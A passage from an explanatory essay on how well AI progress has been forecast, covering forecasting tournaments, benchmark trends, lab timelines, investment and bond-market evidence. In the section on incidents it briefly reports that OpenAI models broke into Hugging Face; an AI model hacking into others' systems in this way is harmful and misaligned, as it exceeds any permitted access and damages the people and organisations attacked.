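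Popper also described what he called the Oedipus effect, in which a prediction influences the event it predicts. If everyone believed a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, people would sell on the third day, and the fall would come early. Forecasts about AI can speed up or slow down the progress they predict. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, so a forecast of rapid progress helps the laboratories raise money for the chips that speed it up. The same forecast can provoke resistance. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and in September several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace because of where they thought the technology was going.

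Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions to a forecast if those reactions are regular enough. Suppose that 900 people will catch a disease if nobody publishes a forecast, and that a published forecast frightens people into preventing half as many cases as it predicts. A forecast of 900 would be wrong, because people would prevent 450 cases and only 450 would remain. If the forecast were 600, people would prevent 300 cases and the remaining 600 would match it.

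The method fails when people's response changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the risk of a serious accident is 80 per cent if AI training continues and 5 per cent if it halts, and a government will halt training if the official estimate passes 50 per cent. Publishing an estimate of 80 per cent would trigger the halt and cut the risk to 5 per cent, while publishing 5 per cent would let training continue and leave the risk at 80 per cent. No single published number would be right, but forecasters could still publish both estimates, 5 per cent with a halt and 80 per cent without one.

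## How well AI progress has been forecast so far

Forecasters can test whether existing models of the future have stopped working by measuring the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead their forecasts still beat a crude baseline. That horizon depends partly on skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Looking 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably as regular forecasters could looking 60 days ahead, and both figures should shrink in a singularity.

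The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models that year, among other things. The median forecast was a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The squared gaps are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. Answering 50 per cent to every question would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the median forecaster, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

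The Brier score ignores the direction of a mistake, but direction helps show whether AI progress is becoming unpredictable. Suppose two people each forecast five test scores and miss every one by ten points. One is always too low, and the other is sometimes low and sometimes high. Adding ten would correct the first person's forecasts, but no single adjustment would correct the second's. Someone who always expects AI to improve too slowly may likewise be wrong about a predictable process. If progress were becoming unpredictable, the errors would more likely scatter in both directions and grow.

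### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters for a tournament about threats to humanity. According to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them now have known outcomes, which the institute scored in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

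AI improved faster than either group expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. Specialists had given that outcome an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these get Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. On three tests of language models, specialists had given the results that models achieved a chance of between 21 and 44 per cent, and superforecasters between 7 and 20 per cent. Events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but both groups underestimated progress in all four cases. One unexpected burst of progress in language models could explain all four misses, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

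The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists had predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So they did not consistently underestimate new technology, and a reader in 2022 could not have corrected their AI forecasts by assuming that they did.

Individually, the forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. These results are poor evidence that the future was unpredictable. If extending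 the trend gives the best forecast, the future is still following the past, so the trend rule would also have to fail before we could call the future unpredictable.

The institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey that closed in December 2025, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The miss looks smaller in light of a reader's comment under the article. The set held only 15 hard problems, so the experts had expected about two correct answers and GPT-5.2 gave five. Earlier models had together solved three of the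 15.

The panel seems to have underestimated the pace of progress again in spring 2026, this time in forecasting METR's task horizon. The task horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public for the longest 80 per cent horizon by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result exceeded the public's forecast and was within about 20 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

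People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting one year ahead. Half of Epoch's 421 respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected fast progress. The table compares their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores include those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was under way.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
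|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points on average, while a guess of "no change" would have missed by about 30. The one-year forecasts were therefore off by about a third as much as that guess, in a field that was moving very fast. Forecasters usually underestimated progress, but sometimes overestimated it.

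Enthusiasts can also overestimate progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records a public forecast that an AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, by the end of the year. The best score was about half that.

AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a more careful forecast from those who expect fast progress. In it, AI systems take over coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. It is therefore fair to judge the scenario's pace against actual progress, even though nobody expected every detail to come true.

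Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared actual progress on each quantity with the progress predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 per cent, but seven of those concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories. The worst benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where they had predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5 per cent.

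In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions by then, so part of the rise may come from the change of questions. They were also assessing their own predictions. Still, if the events in a scenario happen consistently late, a reader can stretch the remaining dates by the same factor, as Kokotajlo does.

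### Dates that keep moving

Most of the famous AI forecasts give dates for events that haven't happened yet, so we can't score them, but we can track how forecasters revise them. If forecasters expect to move a date earlier, they should do so now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests a bias, and large revisions in both directions suggest that the original date contained little information.

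AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median year given for a 50% chance of this was about 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out, it was 2047, 13 years earlier.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later during 2025 and 2026, by contrast, even though models kept improving. By late July 2026 it stood at August 2028. Some of the delay may be due to the question's conditions rather than the progress of AI. They include passing a particular form of Turing test and learning to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, and companies have little reason to attempt either.

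Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their expected dates later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier in the first quarter of 2026, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a laboratory would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A revision of more than a year is large for an event expected in only two or three years.

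A single wrong input can throw a forecast far off. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, built an influential model that estimated when AI companies could afford enough computing power to train a human-level system. A reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation. But her model assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the real rate was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had said she was least certain about this input.

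### A steady index and a worn-out ruler

While the forecast dates shifted, the broadest measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose at a fairly even rate. The index can add harder tests once models master the old ones. In September 2026, Epoch put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024. Lifland and colleagues had used 15 points a year in August. Between OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 in September 2026, the rate was about 16 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues equate 15 points with roughly a tenfold increase in effective computing power, so a steady rise on the index means very fast progress.

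The trend has broken once. Epoch found that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, so anyone who extended the older line would have forecast only about half of the later gain. Growth has been even in the two and a half years since then, but it could still be accelerating slowly, because curves that later diverge widely look alike at first.

METR's task horizon has been the other favourite trend line, but it is becoming hard to measure for the most capable models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI attempt the same ones. The AI succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to that decline and uses it to estimate the task length at which the AI succeeds 50 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent for a stricter version. An accurate estimate requires plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than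 that length. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate lies near or beyond the end of the data and depends on the shape METR assumed for the curve.

METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported the early Mythos model's 50 per cent horizon as "at least 16 hours". The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than the 50 per cent one, so METR could still estimate it for the same model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Longer tasks would extend the range, but they require paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

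A test can't measure progress beyond its maximum score, so only measures still within their range can show whether AI progress itself has become unpredictable. It would be getting less predictable if forecasts of the Epoch index or the 80 per cent horizon missed by more each year, in both directions. Neither measure has shown this pattern yet. The panel's forecasts for the 80 per cent horizon erred in one direction, by being too low, and the Epoch index has stayed near its line.

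Lifland and colleagues point out that even if forecasters could measure the task horizon perfectly, they wouldn't know which horizon would be long enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite one would be. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate, and their assumptions lead to very different dates. An error in the projected curve can matter as much as an error in measurement. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the 80 per cent horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central AI 2027 projection, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had originally published, which contained a mistake.

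### Capability and its consequences

Forecasters have been worse at predicting what will happen to people's jobs, savings and safety than at predicting benchmark scores, which few people care about for their own sake.

Respondents to Epoch's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure. But many respondents also seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even with the correct starting figure, threefold growth would have given only about $19 billion. AI 2027 was more accurate, forecasting $18 billion for its leading company, while OpenAI's actual figure was about $20 billion.

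The same respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to call computers and advancing technology the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Public attention was also the largest error in the August grading of AI 2027, although Lifland and colleagues suspect that they picked a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. Respondents who knew that AI was advancing quickly thus guessed too low on money and too high on public concern.

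One reason is that consequences depend on what people decide to do. A company can have a capable model and too few chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from. Lifland and colleagues tried to connect revenue with capability, and found that the leading developer's revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase on the Epoch index. They aren't confident that this will continue, and assume slower growth from now on.

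Few forecasts about jobs have been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about new hires at the 15 largest technology companies. In both 2019 and 2023, 15 per cent of these hires had a year's experience or less, but by late 2025 the share had dropped to 7 per cent. The median expert expects it to stay near 7 per cent until 2040. Given the recent drop, this forecast seems to reflect uncertainty about which way the share will move.

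Incidents are even harder to forecast. The rise in OpenAI's cybersecurity rating during 2025 was a fair warning that its models were getting better at hacking, but nobody could have predicted from it that they would break into Hugging Face the following July. Forecasters also cannot calculate odds from past cases, as Knight's champagne maker could, because serious AI incidents are too few and too recent.

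### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have also become good at forecasting. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected from the systems' improving scores that they could overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest between January and April 2026 in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions on subjects from elections to petrol prices. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The professionals won by 1.25 points a question, which means they typically gave the right answer about 1 per cent more probability than the bots did. A lead that small could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the lead was 20 points, or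 about 22 per cent more probability. Individual professionals still had an edge in 2026, since nine of the ten beat every bot.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that during the contest Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent, so forecasters underestimated AI at forecasting as well. One cup is weak evidence, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The ForecastBench benchmark provides better evidence. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on it. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, which sells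 human forecasts, makes the sound objection that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of AI hype, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. AI could match trained people without contradicting their prediction, but a large and growing lead would refute it. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks it should be clear within two years whether they are right.

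If machines do overtake human forecasters, we could become able to predict further ahead even as AI speeds the world up, a possibility that Vinge's argument leaves out. But machine forecasts have their weakest record on the questions that bear on AI policy. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely a treaty was between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, and they gave it 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. He wasn't persuaded, because such an event is unlike anything in the tournaments, though he admits that he rejected the machines' forecasts the first time they really challenged his views. Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as the risk of an accident with a halt and without one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly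 worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

### How far the record reaches

Some things about AI can be predicted a year ahead: forecasters who knew the field predicted benchmark scores fairly well, though they predicted social effects much less well. Over about three years, the specialists and superforecasters of 2022 were badly wrong about when AI would reach particular milestones, consistently expecting them too late. Forecasts of faster progress, such as AI 2027, have since overestimated its pace by a moderate amount.

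Forecasts that look ten or more years ahead have hardly any track record. The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The world of 2040 may be unforeseeable, but the same claim about the future, like Popper's argument, would have applied just as well in earlier decades.

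Testing whether the prediction horizon is shrinking requires the same kind of forecast from similar people every year. The groups behind the 2025 survey ran another for 2026. If its forecasts turn out to reduce the error from assuming no change by much less than two-thirds, on benchmarks where scores can still rise, that would be some of the first direct evidence for the claim Altman and Musk made in July.

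## What laboratories, investors and forecasters expect, and why they disagree

People who forecast advanced AI often give dates for different events. Someone who expects AI to design its own successor in 2028 can also believe AI won't beat good professionals at every office job until 2050. The table therefore gives each forecaster's definition beside the date. Jack Clark's entry comes from the text of his Oxford lecture, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (2026). The last row comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

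| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in March 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter": AI that matches Nobel prize winners in most fields, running as millions of copies | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | By March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI so useful that a laboratory would sooner lose all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (median) |
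| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests and learns an Atari game | August 2028 (median) |
| Clark | AI that designs its own successor without help | December 2028 |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | About even odds by 2030 |
| Metaculus users | "General" AI, which must also assemble a model car | October 2032 (median) |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
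| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Marcus | Superintelligence | "Most likely not this decade" |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | An economy that AI has changed as much as electricity did | Over decades |

OpenAI's date is a target, and a company may announce a target that it has only a moderate chance of meeting. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians assume that most of its experts will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, and the experts put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Their median year under that assumption is 2050. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, half of 80 per cent, so their median without the assumption would be later than 2050.

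### What form it takes, and when

OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to automate AI research before most other work. Much of that research consists of writing programs and running experiments, and a machine can often check its own results in these tasks. Clark thinks a system able to build its successor could come within two years, "and possibly sooner". He reasons that performance has risen fairly predictably as companies have paid for more data and computing power, so their present spending means some further progress is "already locked in". That spending secures more computing power, but people who expect slower progress question how much capability each extra dollar will add.

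Hassabis sets a broader test, since an AI that does research well might still lack some human abilities. He has said that reaching AGI may take one or two further breakthroughs. Axios reported that he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August to concentrate on AGI. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate machine-learning research, starting with improvements to its own AI designs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no date and described a personal helper for each user rather than a machine that takes over research.

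Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text will not get there however large it grows, because it has no good model of the physical world to plan with. He left Meta in 2025 to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. Language models' recent successes in mathematics weaken the claim that they can't reason, but they hardly test whether such a model could handle physical tasks such as running a kitchen.

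Among the forecasters, the AI Futures Project expects much the same sequence as the laboratories. Metaculus users are nearly as confident. Since autumn 2023, they have consistently put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95 per cent, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who use a definition that is harder to meet, put the chance at about 40 per cent by 2050.

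The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, describes three courses for AI progress as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop because data or energy runs short, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply because AI speeds up AI research.

### How fast the economy changes

Economists differ even more about the effects. Wachter and Wachter (2026) describe the extremes in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points in total over ten years, while Dario Amodei expects it to compress decades of scientific progress into years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, uses growth of about 30 per cent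 a year as a rough benchmark for transformative AI. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than three years. At 9 per cent, roughly the rate in the scenario that Clark presented in Bangkok, doubling takes eight years, and at 2.5 per cent it takes 28.

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change even if the models keep improving quickly. After someone invents a method, others have to build useful products with it, and organisations can adopt those products only as fast as they learn to work differently. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years because owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. Output rose once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Similarly, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model in 2028 might need years of trials, retraining and legal changes before it treats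 patients differently.

Their essay gives no date for AGI, because they don't think crossing such a threshold would by itself transform the economy. It still makes a forecast that events could count against. If output per worker in rich countries grew by 5 per cent a year through the early 2030s, their view would be hard to defend, but another high exam score by an AI model would hardly affect it.

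### What investors are paying for

The largest technology companies are spending as if the faster forecasts were at least partly right. Wachter and Wachter calculate that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, although none of the five companies had issued formal guidance for that year. The 2026 total equals about 2.4 per cent of American output, while telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 per cent in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things like warehouses.

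Wachter and Wachter then work backwards from this spending to the growth that would justify it. In their model, a profit-seeking company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity, so a leap in investment implies a leap in productivity. They estimate a leap of about 2.7-fold for the AI sector, which would add 5 percentage points to the economy's total growth by 2030. Their most extreme scenario adds 58 points, but it requires further leaps of the same size, to which they assign a 50 per cent chance in each of two years. That probability represents maximum uncertainty and produces a range of outcomes in line with industry forecasts, so the 58 points are not independent evidence that the industry is right. The 5-point estimate rests on what companies spend, and is only as reliable as those companies' judgement of their own prospects.

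Investors also back firms that aim directly at recursive self-improvement. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for this purpose, and that Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures led the funding of Discovery Loop. Such investors need not think success is likely. If success would make a stake worth a hundred times its price, a 2 per cent chance of success makes it a good bet on average.

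Share prices are no easier to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people buy AI shares as insurance. If AI displaces their livelihoods, the shares will pay out when they need the money, so they accept a high price now. High valuations could therefore reflect fear of displacement as well as hope. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but an AI system generated everything in the paper except the preface, so the paper is also a small piece of evidence about automated research.

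People who warn of a bubble start from the same figures. Wachter and Wachter say the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a boom that can help sustain itself. Rising share prices enrich people who save much of their gains, the extra saving lowers interest rates, and low rates support both share prices and investment.

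David Beckworth, Halperin's interviewer, suggested that either the investors would eventually go bankrupt or AI would take off. Halperin thought an outcome in between was quite possible, as in the late 1990s, in which AI companies earn a great deal and growth rises but stays far below 30 per cent. A crash would not settle what the technology can do. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables during the internet boom, went bankrupt in 2002, but the internet kept growing.

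### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates seem a better guide than share prices, because prosperity and catastrophe should both push them up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a post of January 2023, which they later turned into an academic paper. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and neither do people who expect to be dead. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest. A simple version of the standard equation is

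r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, raising growth from 2 to 30 per cent increases r by 28 percentage points, and a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction increases it by 5.

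In March 2026 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75 per cent. Halperin called this the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical norm, and concluded that investors are not strongly confident that explosive growth is coming soon. He added that growth of 5 per cent, though astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. Chow and colleagues had left open the possibility that rates are low because investors are badly wrong about AI. Anyone who knew better could then profit by borrowing cheaply before other investors found out.

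Halperin's words about confidence matter. Suppose that growth will stay at 2 per cent for ten years and then jump to 30 per cent for twenty. If investors were certain of this, and γ were 1, the 30-year real rate would be about 18 points higher than usual. If they gave it a 50 per cent chance, the rate would be only about 2.4 points higher, and at a 10 per cent chance less than 0.4 points. This is because a fixed payment is worth almost nothing to people who have become more than a hundred times richer than they expected. A 10 per cent chance of that future cuts the price of a 30-year bond by roughly 10 per cent, which adds little to the annual yield when spread over thirty years. So interest rates are good evidence that investors are not sure of explosive growth, but they don't show clearly whether investors give it a 10 per cent chance.

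Real rates have since risen further. Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reported that the yield at an August auction was the highest for that kind of bond since October 2001. The 30-year real yield had reached 3.19 per cent by 23 November, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026), and the ten-year yield had risen about one percentage point in a year, to 2.78 per cent.

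Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks bond yields may be rising because investors expect an AI productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Mint's *The robust US economy powers through rate increases and rising bond yields* gives other reasons, including the Federal Reserve's first rate increase in three years, heavy government debt and worries about oil prices. Companies that borrow to build data centres also push rates up now, whether or not AI later transforms the economy.

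GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* advises bond investors to worry about inflation and recession before they worry about losing control of AI. It mentions a researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. By a simple equation, a 10 per cent chance would add about one point to the ten-year interest rate. The rate did rise by about that much in a year, but ordinary economic news can explain a rise of that size.

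Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. They took the 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared government bond yields in the weeks around those dates with yields around 5,000 sets of randomly drawn dates. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

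The fall typically began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around the same time. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Leaving out any one release did not change the pattern much. But the effect is small enough for other news to matter. Enna reports that yields briefly fell by about 0.09 points in August when the Treasury announced it would buy back more long-term bonds.

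In a simple model, these results imply that each release would have persuaded investors either that consumption would grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an end to scarcity, was about 0.1 percentage points lower. Over 30 releases the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors in November 2022 would have had to put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.9 per cent a year or more, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi recognise that the figures may seem surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

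One explanation is that AI's gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model with different kinds of investors in which the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. Caballero's explanation is that newly rich shareholders save more. A third explanation is that faster growth makes American government debt safer, but the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against it.

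The original argument also treats growth as a single quantity, which Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes. Andrews and Farboodi mention models in which growth increases the variety of goods. In such a world, a rich person could still have good uses for extra money, and so a reason to save.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) found that the result depends on which releases are counted. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the releases of 24 closed models and rose by about as much around those of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The paper also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus date forward and releases that put it back. Its sample differs from the one in Andrews and Farboodi's latest version, and both are small, but their strongest result depends on a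 difference between those two groups.

If good news about AI does push yields down, Halperin cannot infer from low long-term rates that investors think transformative AI is far away. Uncertainty could also keep rates low even if investors expect rapid growth. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth is about 7 per cent a year, yet the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point, because people who are unsure of the future save more. The bond evidence gives some support to the idea that investors take AI progress seriously, but it does not show when they expect transformative AI to arrive.

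### Where the gaps come from

Different definitions explain part of the spread in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's question requires AI to beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation, so a single occupation could delay the date by years. But Metaculus users expect an AI that can also assemble a model car about 15 years before the institute's panel expects one that needs no physical skills. If the difficulty of physical work were the only difference between the questions, the Metaculus date would be later.

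Forecasters also disagree about which past cases (reference classes) to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. Halperin compares transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth sped up, and he thinks economic history makes another such acceleration quite possible in the long run. The AI Futures Project extends recent trends in AI capability and arrives at a timeline of a few years. Choosing among these comparisons requires deciding whether AI is more like a new motor or a new workforce, and counting past cases won't settle that.

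People who disagree slightly about bottlenecks can disagree widely about growth. If AI does 90 per cent of a company's tasks instantly and the other tasks take as long as before, the company can work at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99 per cent, the limit is a hundred times, so two people who agree about almost everything AI can do could still differ tenfold about how much faster the company can work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the growth models and calls their results "radically assumption-sensitive". Much depends on how easily machines can replace people and on which tasks hold up the others. In one set of scenarios, wages may rise, stagnate or collapse.

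Clark's description of Anthropic could support either side. Once Claude wrote most of the company's code, employees spent more time checking it, and the company had to put more effort into tools for testing and reviewing so much code. Clark says that people often slow the AI systems down, and he wants to find ways for people to get out of the way. Narayanan and Kapoor could take the same observation as a reason to expect delay, particularly in hospitals and courts, where people will be slower to give up checking the AI's work.

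Incentives also contribute to the disagreement. Marcus writes that making outlandish claims is practically part of a chief executive's job. Forecasts of rapid progress help laboratories raise money and recruit staff, and well-known sceptics have audiences to keep. Even if everyone were sincere, there would be some disagreement, because people who believe that AI will soon transform the world are more likely to work on it. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on questions that resolve within months, where expecting little change is usually right, and bond traders' bonuses depend on this year's results.

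In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could narrow such a gap. It recruited 22 people for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. Half were specialists who worried about AI, and half were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

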